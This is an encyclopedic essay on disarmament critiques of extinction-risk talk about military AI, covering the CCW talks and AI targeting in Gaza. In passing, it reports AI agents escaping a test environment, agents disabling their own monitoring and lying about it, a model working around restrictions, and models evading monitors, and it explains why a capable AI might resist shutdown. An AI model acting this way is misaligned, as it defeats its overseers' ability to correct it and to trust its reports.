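# Humanitarian disarmament critiques of existential-risk framings of military AI

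## Humanitarian disarmament, existential risk and the people who speak for each

Advocates of humanitarian disarmament judge weapons by the harm they do to people and seek to prevent and remedy that harm through law. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Both concerns now arise in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Armies already use AI to help choose whom to attack, and some scientists who build AI warn that far more capable systems could one day kill everyone. Some disarmament scholars and critics of the AI industry argue that warnings about extinction hinder efforts to address the attacks. Catastrophic-risk advocates, the people and organisations that prioritise preventing extinction or other very large disasters from AI, dispute this, and some have campaigned against AI weapons since 2015.

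### From landmines to killer robots

Governments traditionally negotiated limits on weapons to make themselves safer from one another. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2012) contrasts this with a newer approach that starts from the harm weapons do to civilians. Bonnie Docherty, who works on arms at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, dates that approach to 1997, when states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. An antipersonnel mine can injure whoever steps on it long after the soldiers have left. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which explode only later, when a farmer, a child or a returning refugee disturbs them. Campaigners cited such injuries to argue for remedies as well as a ban, so the 1997 treaty also obliges its parties to clear mined land and help survivors.

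The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. States negotiated both agreements outside the United Nations (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*), so a single objecting government could not hold them up.

Docherty describes the approach as people-centred in its purpose, process and provisions. Its purpose is to end civilian suffering, whereas older arms control served what states saw as their security. Civil society groups and survivors help to make the law. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School, gives much the same definition but adds environmental harm. The same approach produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so its adherents have never confined themselves to small weapons or small death tolls. A campaign is humanitarian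 in this sense if it argues from what a weapon does to bodies, homes and land, at whatever scale.

In JRS's *Joint civil society statement on humanitarian disarmament* (2025), which Docherty delivered at the UN, civil society groups credited their movement with saving countless lives over three decades. There is some evidence for this. By the clinic's count, 94 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have finished clearing their land. But in 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty, citing national security.

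Stop Killer Robots applied this method to weapons that choose their own targets. The campaign formed in October 2012 and launched the following April, when Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that its members included groups central to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. It wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition had grown to 301 organisations in 76 countries by the end of that year.

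It had also widened its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting and, more broadly, the automation of harm by armed actors. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director, writes of a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with a weapon aimed at the person the data describe. Campaigners use the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data that machines use to make decisions that harm them.

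### Where the fear of extinction came from

The idea that machines might displace their makers is older than the electronic computer. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines holding supremacy over the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 warned the public to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. Academics wrote little about it for a long time afterwards, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to change that.

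Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For it to cause extinction, developers would first have to build it and give it aims that differ, perhaps only slightly, from the ones they intended. Being switched off or rewritten would hinder almost any aim, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to resist both. If it were better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and hacking, it might succeed, and nobody could then correct its aims. People might die simply because the system had other uses for the land, energy and habitable climate they need.

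Sceptics contest all of these steps, starting with the claim that someone will build superintelligence. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, defines superintelligence as hypothetical and says that nobody should treat it as AI's inevitable future.

Concern about extinction is strong among effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and among longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future. AlgorithmWatch criticizes effective altruists for taking a narrow view of human reason from decision theory and economics. That criticism applies to only some of the people who worry about extinction. A person can fear a disaster that kills everyone now alive without thinking about future generations.

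The best-known expression of the worry is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it. So did Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, which is some evidence that concern about disarmament and concern about extinction do not belong to separate camps. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and anyone who suspects a commercial motive will point to them first.

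### Weapons, recommendations and control

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and drones whose remote pilots make every targeting decision. Bruun and colleagues report that states cannot agree whether the definition should include the word "lethal", or whether the weapon must identify targets as well as select them.

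An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. For example, a program might rank a city's phone users by their resemblance to known fighters and send the top names to an officer for approval. Critics often cite Israel's Lavender system, used in Gaza, as a case.

The officer's formal approval is not enough for meaningful human control, the demand that people understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. Someone who approves a list of names without the time or information to question any of them does not meet that demand. The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit in New York, made this point when presenting *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*,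 the institute's joint report with Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. According to Khlaaf, militaries chain together several algorithms, each with its own flaws, so that one system's errors become another's inputs, and people then accept the result without corroborating it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, for example because it has copied itself to computers that its operators can neither find nor shut down. Whether real cases qualify is arguable. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In press comments collected by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf attributed this to operators setting "a task with poor parameters" in an environment that let the models connect to an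 outside service for downloading software, a more ordinary explanation than the headlines' warnings of machines gone rogue.

Campaigners also write about losing control, but in a different sense. The International Human Rights Clinic presents armed drones and the decision-support systems that Israel has used in Gaza as a warning of the loss of meaningful human control over the use of force. People can lose this kind of control completely even when the machine works exactly as designed and anyone in the chain of command could still switch it off.

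The difference also applies to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims someone intends for it. A targeting system that picks out exactly the people its commander wants dead is aligned with the commander's aims, whether or not those aims are lawful.

### An early alliance

Relations between the two groups began well. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the Huffington Post, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They gave autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term danger and noted that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. Stop Killer Robots lists the article among the resources on its website, in a summary that calls the four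 "science luminaries".

Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has worked on both problems since. In July 2015 it released its open letter at a major AI conference, calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The campaign's side of the debate already used similar wording. More than 34,000 people have signed the letter. The institute later made the film *Slaughterbots*, and in 2018 it published *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in which Ariel Conn warned that machines able to identify and kill a person unaided were quickly becoming real. In March 2023 the institute called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Seven months later it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter asking for American policies against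 both present harms and emerging threats.

The allies agreed more on a ban than on the reasons for it. The signatories of the 2015 letter feared an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them and the surplus would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They also feared a public backlash against their own field, and thought AI could make battlefields safer in many other ways. Their argument does not include international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or redress for victims. A veteran of the landmine campaign could have willingly signed the letter and still found its reasoning closer to traditional arms control than to the 1997 treaty banning landmines.

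### Who makes the charge, and how openly

Elke Schwarz makes this critique most openly. Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of technical, legal and ethical experts that sits on the Stop Killer Robots steering committee. In *Conjuring the End*, Schwarz (2025) argues that those who want to build AI as fast as possible and those who fear it will destroy humanity are telling the same quasi-religious story, in which AI is inevitable and brings either salvation or doom. Schwarz contends that people who appear to know the future gain power over it, and that the story raises the valuations of AI companies, enriches their investors and shuts out any idea of progress that does not depend on AI. That essay discusses military matters in only a sentence or two. Schwarz takes them up in *When War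 Becomes a Tech Product*, which criticises venture capital for habits that make war a way to test products and treat failure as progress.

Khlaaf, whose background is in safety engineering, including a period as a contractor at OpenAI, is nearly as direct. In comments gathered by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says the rogue-machine version of the Hugging Face episode was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem, and dismisses Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model as "a marketing post". For Khlaaf, the real problem is that militaries are coming to accept language models for targeting even though these models fabricate answers and are often wrong. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the debate over which "red lines" AI companies should hold to in their dealings with the US Department of War. That debate is not about extinction, so Khlaaf's criticism extends to any discussion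 that assumes the technology works.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight algorithmic discrimination, adopts the vocabulary of existential risk without accusing anyone. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked about superintelligent AI as a threat to the species, Buolamwini answered that the "x-risk" to worry about was being "excoded", meaning harmed by AI systems. Buolamwini's first example was lethal autonomous weapons, followed by the slower deaths that result when AI systems keep people from health care, housing and work.

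Ray Acheson leads the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915. Acheson's policy position goes further than any of the others', since WILPF wants to prohibit all military use of AI. In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Acheson (2025) bases the case on bias, surveillance, environmental damage, war profiteering and the people AI has already helped to kill, but does not criticise talk of extinction. The closest Acheson comes is quoting the writer Dan McQuillan, who attributes the danger of weaponised AI to the technology being "a bit crap" and not to any overwhelming power. Elsewhere in the submission, Acheson allows that machine learning could one day supersede human control, an idea that catastrophic-risk advocates would recognise.

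Some AI researchers have made a milder version of the complaint. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, observe that autonomous weapons have lately received little attention compared with the risks of superintelligence, although worrying about them requires fewer assumptions about how the technology will develop.

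Stop Killer Robots does not mention extinction or superintelligence in its mission statement, its 2025 annual report or its *About Us*. The mission statement refers to "threats to humanity and human dignity", but the threats it names are autonomous weapons, digital dehumanisation and automated harm. The only visible sign of the coalition's view on existential risk is the listing of the 2014 article, which suggests a friendly one. A speech or blog post since 2013 may well touch on the subject, but the coalition has not made it part of its stated purpose.

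Nor do campaigners seem to feel crowded out. The clinic at Harvard interviewed fourteen of them for its 2026 guide, and the obstacles it describes include treaty withdrawals, rearmament, public fear, visa rules and a fall of more than 30 percent in humanitarian funding. Competition from talk of AI and extinction is not on the list. The objections therefore belong to particular scholars and research institutes, and they are separable, since a person can hold any one of them and reject the others:

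- Distraction: attention to extinction from AI reduces attention to the harm that AI does now, including to people whom armies select for attack with its help.
- Service to industry: stories in which AI will either save or destroy the world make its builders look more powerful and more necessary than they are, and so bring them money and influence.
- Neglect of victims: those who speak for humanity as a whole leave out the particular people whom AI systems injure and kill.

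## What counts as speculative, from killer robots in 2013 to superintelligence in 2026

All three objections are stronger if extinction from AI is speculative, because people can more easily dismiss a worry as a distraction or a sales pitch when they see no good reason to expect it to come true. AlgorithmWatch argues that the risk is speculative, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a milder version of that argument. But some governments once made the same complaint about killer robots, and campaigners had to explain why states should ban a weapon that no army seemed to have.

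### The charge of futurism in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which its parties add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. The meetings on autonomous weapons were informal until December 2016, when the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met in November 2017, according to Lawfare.

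The campaign's early opponents argued largely from law. At the 2014 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2014) replied to those who thought existing international humanitarian law was sufficient that if it could deal with every problematic weapon "there would be no need for the CCW to exist". But Human Rights Watch also described the weapons as a new method of warfare that should never come into existence, and nobody in that exchange claimed that armies already had them.

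Russia objected that the weapons did not yet exist. At the UN in New York in 2017, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*, it warned against "attempts to impose preventive limitations or prohibitions" on what it called a prospective type of weapon. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan repeated their calls for a ban at the same session. On 10 November, days before the expert group first met, Russia said in a written statement that "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems remains the main problem". Defense One (2017) summarised the Russian case as a claim that defining the weapons was too hard, not yet necessary and a threat to legitimate technology, and judged it a lawyerly attempt to stop progress towards a ban. In a working paper for the expert group, the Russian Federation (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", which it blamed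 on the lack of operating weapons and of an agreed definition.

Britain defined autonomous weapons in a way that made them a future technology. In 2017 UNA-UK, the United Nations Association's British branch, objected that the Ministry of Defence reserved the term for machines with a hypothetical "ability to understand higher-level intent". That definition would exclude a drone that could find and kill people unaided but did not understand its commander's purposes. UNA-UK feared that this gave developers permission to build such weapons.

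The American position was milder. Meier (2016), speaking for the US delegation in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, looked forward to more talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that would clarify complex issues and identify "possible future work". The statement favored further discussion without calling the subject unreal.

Most states did not share Russia's position. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Acheson (2017) reported from the first formal meeting that most states wanted the group to continue with a mandate for concrete results, and that a majority thought a legally binding instrument was the best option.

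### Slaughterbots and its critic

The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots* that same month. In the seven-minute film, an executive on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill American politicians and university students. Stuart Russell says at the end that the film is more than speculation because it shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

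Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in IEEE Spectrum in December 2017 with *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. Scharre disputed four assumptions about what would happen if someone built such a drone: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could then carry out large coordinated attacks. He did not deny that someone could build one, but he thought these assumptions ranged from doubtful to fanciful, and suggested that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

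Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered in the same magazine in January 2018. Their main argument was that a handful of people could launch any number of autonomous weapons, because each weapon needs no operator of its own. They also explained that they had made a film because defence officials kept dismissing the subject by saying that "Skynet", the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was not going to happen. The four replied that a machine rebellion had nothing to do with the danger of people using these weapons for mass killing. Tegmark and Russell had warned about superintelligent machines in 2014, but now had to separate drones from that fear to get a hearing.

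Since then, Russell and colleagues' claims about the technology have held up better than their claims about its use. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, cited activists as saying that armies had already used drones able to strike targets independently in some conflict zones. It added that such use was not yet widespread. Scharre's doubts about mass production and mass attack were reasonable and remain so.

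### Blinding lasers, and the future arriving

Campaigners had a precedent for banning a weapon before any army had used it in war. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a fourth protocol, which bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued in a memorandum to delegates that many of the reasons for this protocol applied equally to autonomous weapons and that it showed a preemptive ban was possible.

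In a 2017 statement quoted in TechSpot's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, Russia accepted that states have banned prospective weapons before but denied that this was an argument for doing so again, saying that autonomous weapons are a far wider and more complex class. This argument has some merit. An inspector can recognise a laser built to blind by its purpose, whereas programmers can add autonomy to a drone, a tank or a submarine with new software.

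The protocol on blinding lasers is also a limited precedent. By 1995 developers in the United States and China had built laser weapons that could damage eyes, so the protocol came after their invention, though before their use in war. The precedent is a good reply to the objection that a weapon has not yet hurt anyone, but a weaker reply to the objection that nobody has built it. It is weaker still for anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, because there is no prototype to inspect.

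Over time, the campaign needed the precedent less. Speaking at the UN on 12 May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) recalled that when it began, "autonomous weapons were seen as a future problem". It said this was no longer so, citing the reported use in Gaza and Ukraine of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy", but it did not say that any of them was fully autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, went further in August 2026. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called these weapons "already a reality" and said they were spreading fast.

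### The Review Conference of November 2026

If a lack of working samples had been the main problem, reports of working samples should have helped. In 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument, by consensus and without deciding whether it would be binding. Support for the resulting text grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 states took that view a year later. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

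The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and before the meeting Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start them. Midway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) gives a similar figure of "nearly 100". The campaign's count is higher than the figure of 70 because a state can want a treaty without accepting a particular draft as the starting point.

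The majority did not get the negotiations it wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank. The account is detailed but comes from one side, since Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigned for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

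In the end, states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, and left its legal status unsettled. Løvold and The Brussels Times name the United States and Russia as the opponents of a binding mandate, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, but also a glass half full or half empty.

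Russia therefore kept objecting after the reason it gave in 2017 no longer applied. In the closing days, the dispute was over whether a new instrument should mainly clarify existing law, which is close to the position Human Rights Watch was already answering in 2014. This suggests that the complaint about speculation was never the main obstacle, and that a government with weapons to protect may find "speculative" a convenient word. It does not prove that the complaint was insincere, since Russia always had other reasons as well.

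Tegmark and Schwarz disagree about extinction, but they wanted the same thing from this treaty, and both condemned the outcome. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue", and Schwarz called the result a "damp squib".

### Four things that "speculative" can mean

Calling a danger speculative can mean that the dangerous thing does not exist, that nobody knows how it would cause harm, that there is no evidence about how likely the harm is, or that nobody knows when it will come. A danger can be speculative in one sense but not the others, and people who accuse each other of speculation often don't make clear which sense they mean.

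Three scholars of technology and society make the fullest recent critique of claims about AI and extinction in *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk, then read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit. They examined how the papers defined AI, how they handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions they took into account. They concluded that bold, poorly supported claims were common, and that attention should move from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and governments build and use AI now.

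#### Does the thing exist?

Campaigners themselves said that killer robots did not exist in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 report that helped to start the campaign, treated them as weapons of the future. Some existing weapons did meet the broader definition of an autonomous weapon system, which does not require the target to be a person. The Phalanx gun can shoot down missiles approaching a warship without waiting for an order, and the Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches for radars and dives on them. Both were decades old or nearly so. But as far as anyone could tell, no army had a machine that could search a town for people and decide which of them to kill.

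Superintelligence does not exist in December 2026 either, and no known AI system has permanently escaped human control. But agents have acted against instructions. Besides the break-out that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The same month, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes its model Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Because it could still restrict Claude in this way, it had not lost control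 of the model, even though Claude had disobeyed.

Definitions matter as much here as they did in Geneva. Loss of control has already arrived if every disobedient agent counts as an example, but not if only superintelligence does. Britain could likewise say that autonomous weapons did not exist, because its definition excluded a drone that failed to understand higher-level intent. Under the narrower definitions, it is true that neither danger exists yet. This does little to settle the debate, because a risk is by definition something that has not yet happened, and nobody could act after extinction.

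#### Does anyone know how it would happen?

It was clear in 2013 how a killer robot would work. A camera would take a picture, software would classify what was in it, a motor would steer and an explosive would detonate. Engineers had already built all the parts, and even Scharre disputed only what people would do with the finished weapon. The criticism that killer robots were speculative is therefore wrong about the weapon itself, but it has some force against the film's scenes of mass murder.

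The mechanism for loss of control is harder to state. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers relied on consciousness, sentience or something similar. One author supposes that AI will acquire motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality. Another divides history at the moment when machines become self-conscious. The reviewers object that these papers assume such a change without explaining how better performance would cause it. This is a good objection to those papers, but the argument for extinction risk does not require a conscious machine, because a program could disable a monitor that obstructs its task without feeling anything.

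There is now evidence for some of the steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that recent models told to escape from weak simulated test environments more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were told to escape, this is evidence of ability, not inclination. OpenAI's two agents were not told to escape, but they may only have been excessively persistent, an explanation that OpenAI itself considered.

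Bareis and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that almost none of the 81 papers discusses chips, money, data centres or politics. An escaped system would need computers and electricity, which people own and can cut off. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the review, argues that growth in machine intelligence will run into physical limits and diminishing returns from research, and that hardware is already improving more slowly.

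The 2026 evidence weakens only part of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, more than extra computing power, have driven recent gains in capability. If so, slower hardware need not mean slow progress. Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the material limits remain. There is now a fairly concrete account of how an agent might evade its overseers, but the account of how it would then resist people trying to stop it, and how everyone would die, is still mostly inference.

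#### Does any evidence bear on how likely it is?

Campaigners in 2013 could point to precursors of autonomous weapons. Armies already operated armed drones by remote control and used automatic weapons against missiles, and they were paying for more autonomy. Campaigners could not derive a probability from these precursors, and nobody could measure how many civilians would be killed by a weapon that did not yet exist. But an autonomous drone was a short step from those machines, and anyone following military research could check whether engineers were working on one.

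Writers on extinction more often offer numbers, and Bareis and colleagues are right to distrust those numbers. In their corpus, one paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another, as they describe it, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 0.05 percent if developers build on language models in a particular way. The two papers address somewhat different questions, but their answers would be closer if data constrained them. Bareis and colleagues add that a figure makes its author seem more objective than a careful description would.

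Their review cannot show that there is no evidence, because they searched in 2024 and only for peer-reviewed work. Much of the research on how AI systems behave appears in company reports and preprints. They also hold that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. That is true of extinction as a whole, but parts of the scenario can be tested. For example, a laboratory can test whether an agent evades its monitor.

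There is also evidence about capability. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 of the company's agents had found it in 88 hours, though mathematicians dispute the credit for the method. Nobody can now say that AI cannot do original intellectual work at the highest level, or that large teams of agents cannot cooperate on it. It is less clear how far this carries over to other work. Bareis and colleagues cite earlier critics who consider it a fallacy to infer general ability from success in one domain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan likewise saw a growing gap in November 2026 between tasks whose results someone can verify and open-ended tasks. Unlike outwitting a government, proving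 a theorem produces a result that is unusually easy to verify.

As of December 2026, it is therefore false to say that there is no evidence for the risk of losing control of AI. Critics can still fairly say that the evidence concerns early steps on the way to extinction, and that nobody can use it to calculate a trustworthy probability of extinction. In 2013, the evidence about killer robots was much closer to the harm people feared.

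#### Does anyone know when?

In this sense, killer robots were speculative in 2013, as superintelligence is in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* cited experts who expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. About twelve years after it came out, the campaign was reporting that something close to them was in use. The forecast seems to have been too cautious, but one case is not enough to assume that the next forecast will be too.

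Forecasts about AI disagree more widely. Several of the papers that Bareis and colleagues read relied on a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. According to Forbes Australia, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Later that month, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. These forecasts are of different events but are far enough apart that nobody should plan around any one of them.

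Not knowing when a danger will arrive is a poor reason to delay making rules for it. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, when the weapons still seemed to lie in the future, and by 2026 they had not agreed to use the word "negotiate". If rules take that long, governments that wait for a firm date will start too late. But the same reasoning could justify precautions against almost any imaginable danger, so governments should also look for a believable mechanism and some evidence before spending time on one.

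Campaigners who called for a ban on killer robots in 2013 cannot consistently dismiss the risk of extinction on the grounds that superintelligence does not exist or that nobody can say when it will arrive. But they can fairly say that how an armed drone could become autonomous was far better understood than how a disobedient AI agent could kill everyone, and they can ask catastrophic-risk advocates for evidence about the later steps toward extinction.

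## AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Critics who want more attention paid to present harm take most of their examples from three wars. Israeli officers have described software that selected people in Gaza for the air force to bomb in their homes. Ukrainian units fly drones that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, American planners used a targeting platform that includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. The armies have confirmed some of this, but other parts come only from anonymous officers or a single drone developer, and Israel denies much of what its officers said.

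### From surveillance to a strike in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had used AI to find targets. The Lavender system marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? tracks them and alerts an officer when they seem to be at home. The Gospel, which +972 had revealed in November 2023, marks buildings that the army says militants use.

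According to the officers, an attack on a suspected junior militant in the first weeks of the war went roughly as follows:

1. The army gathered surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
2. Lavender, which engineers had trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.
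3. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. On days when they ran short of targets, they lowered it.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, since neither group has women in its military wing.
5. Officers entered the name into Where's Daddy? or a similar program and waited for an alert.
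6. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house. It started from the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced this by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half had left, a house of ten people counted as a house of five. Nobody watched the house to check.
7. If the estimate was within the permitted limit, the air force bombed the house. Three officers said it used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive ones.

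The strike could come hours after the alert. In one case an officer described, the target seemed to be home at 8 p.m., and the air force struck at 3 a.m. By then the target had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building.

At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and had "zero added value as a human". Because an officer still approved each name, Lavender was formally a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon.

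Less is public about how the Gospel works, but the army has openly acknowledged using it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the program helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By then Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in about two months. ForcesWatch's *The AI arms race* (2026) quotes a former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, boasting that the army's AI tools produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, half of which were attacked, and that analysts had previously produced 50 in a year. One former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", a phrase repeated in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

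### What the Israeli army denies

The army told Abraham that its programs are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that commanders weigh expected civilian harm separately for each target, that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

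The army's denial that it used any predictive system is hard to believe, because a serving officer had earlier described the kind of scoring it denied. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, identified only as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The colonel described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not call the system Lavender, and he insisted that people make the final decisions.

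The officers' account of hasty approval has weaker support, since it rests on their word alone. It is also compatible with part of the denial, because an army can have a directive that requires independent checks and officers who skip them under pressure. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott compared the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) and found them partly consistent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), is more critical of the army. It concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports unless Israel gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) finds that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on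 faulty data and inexact approximations.

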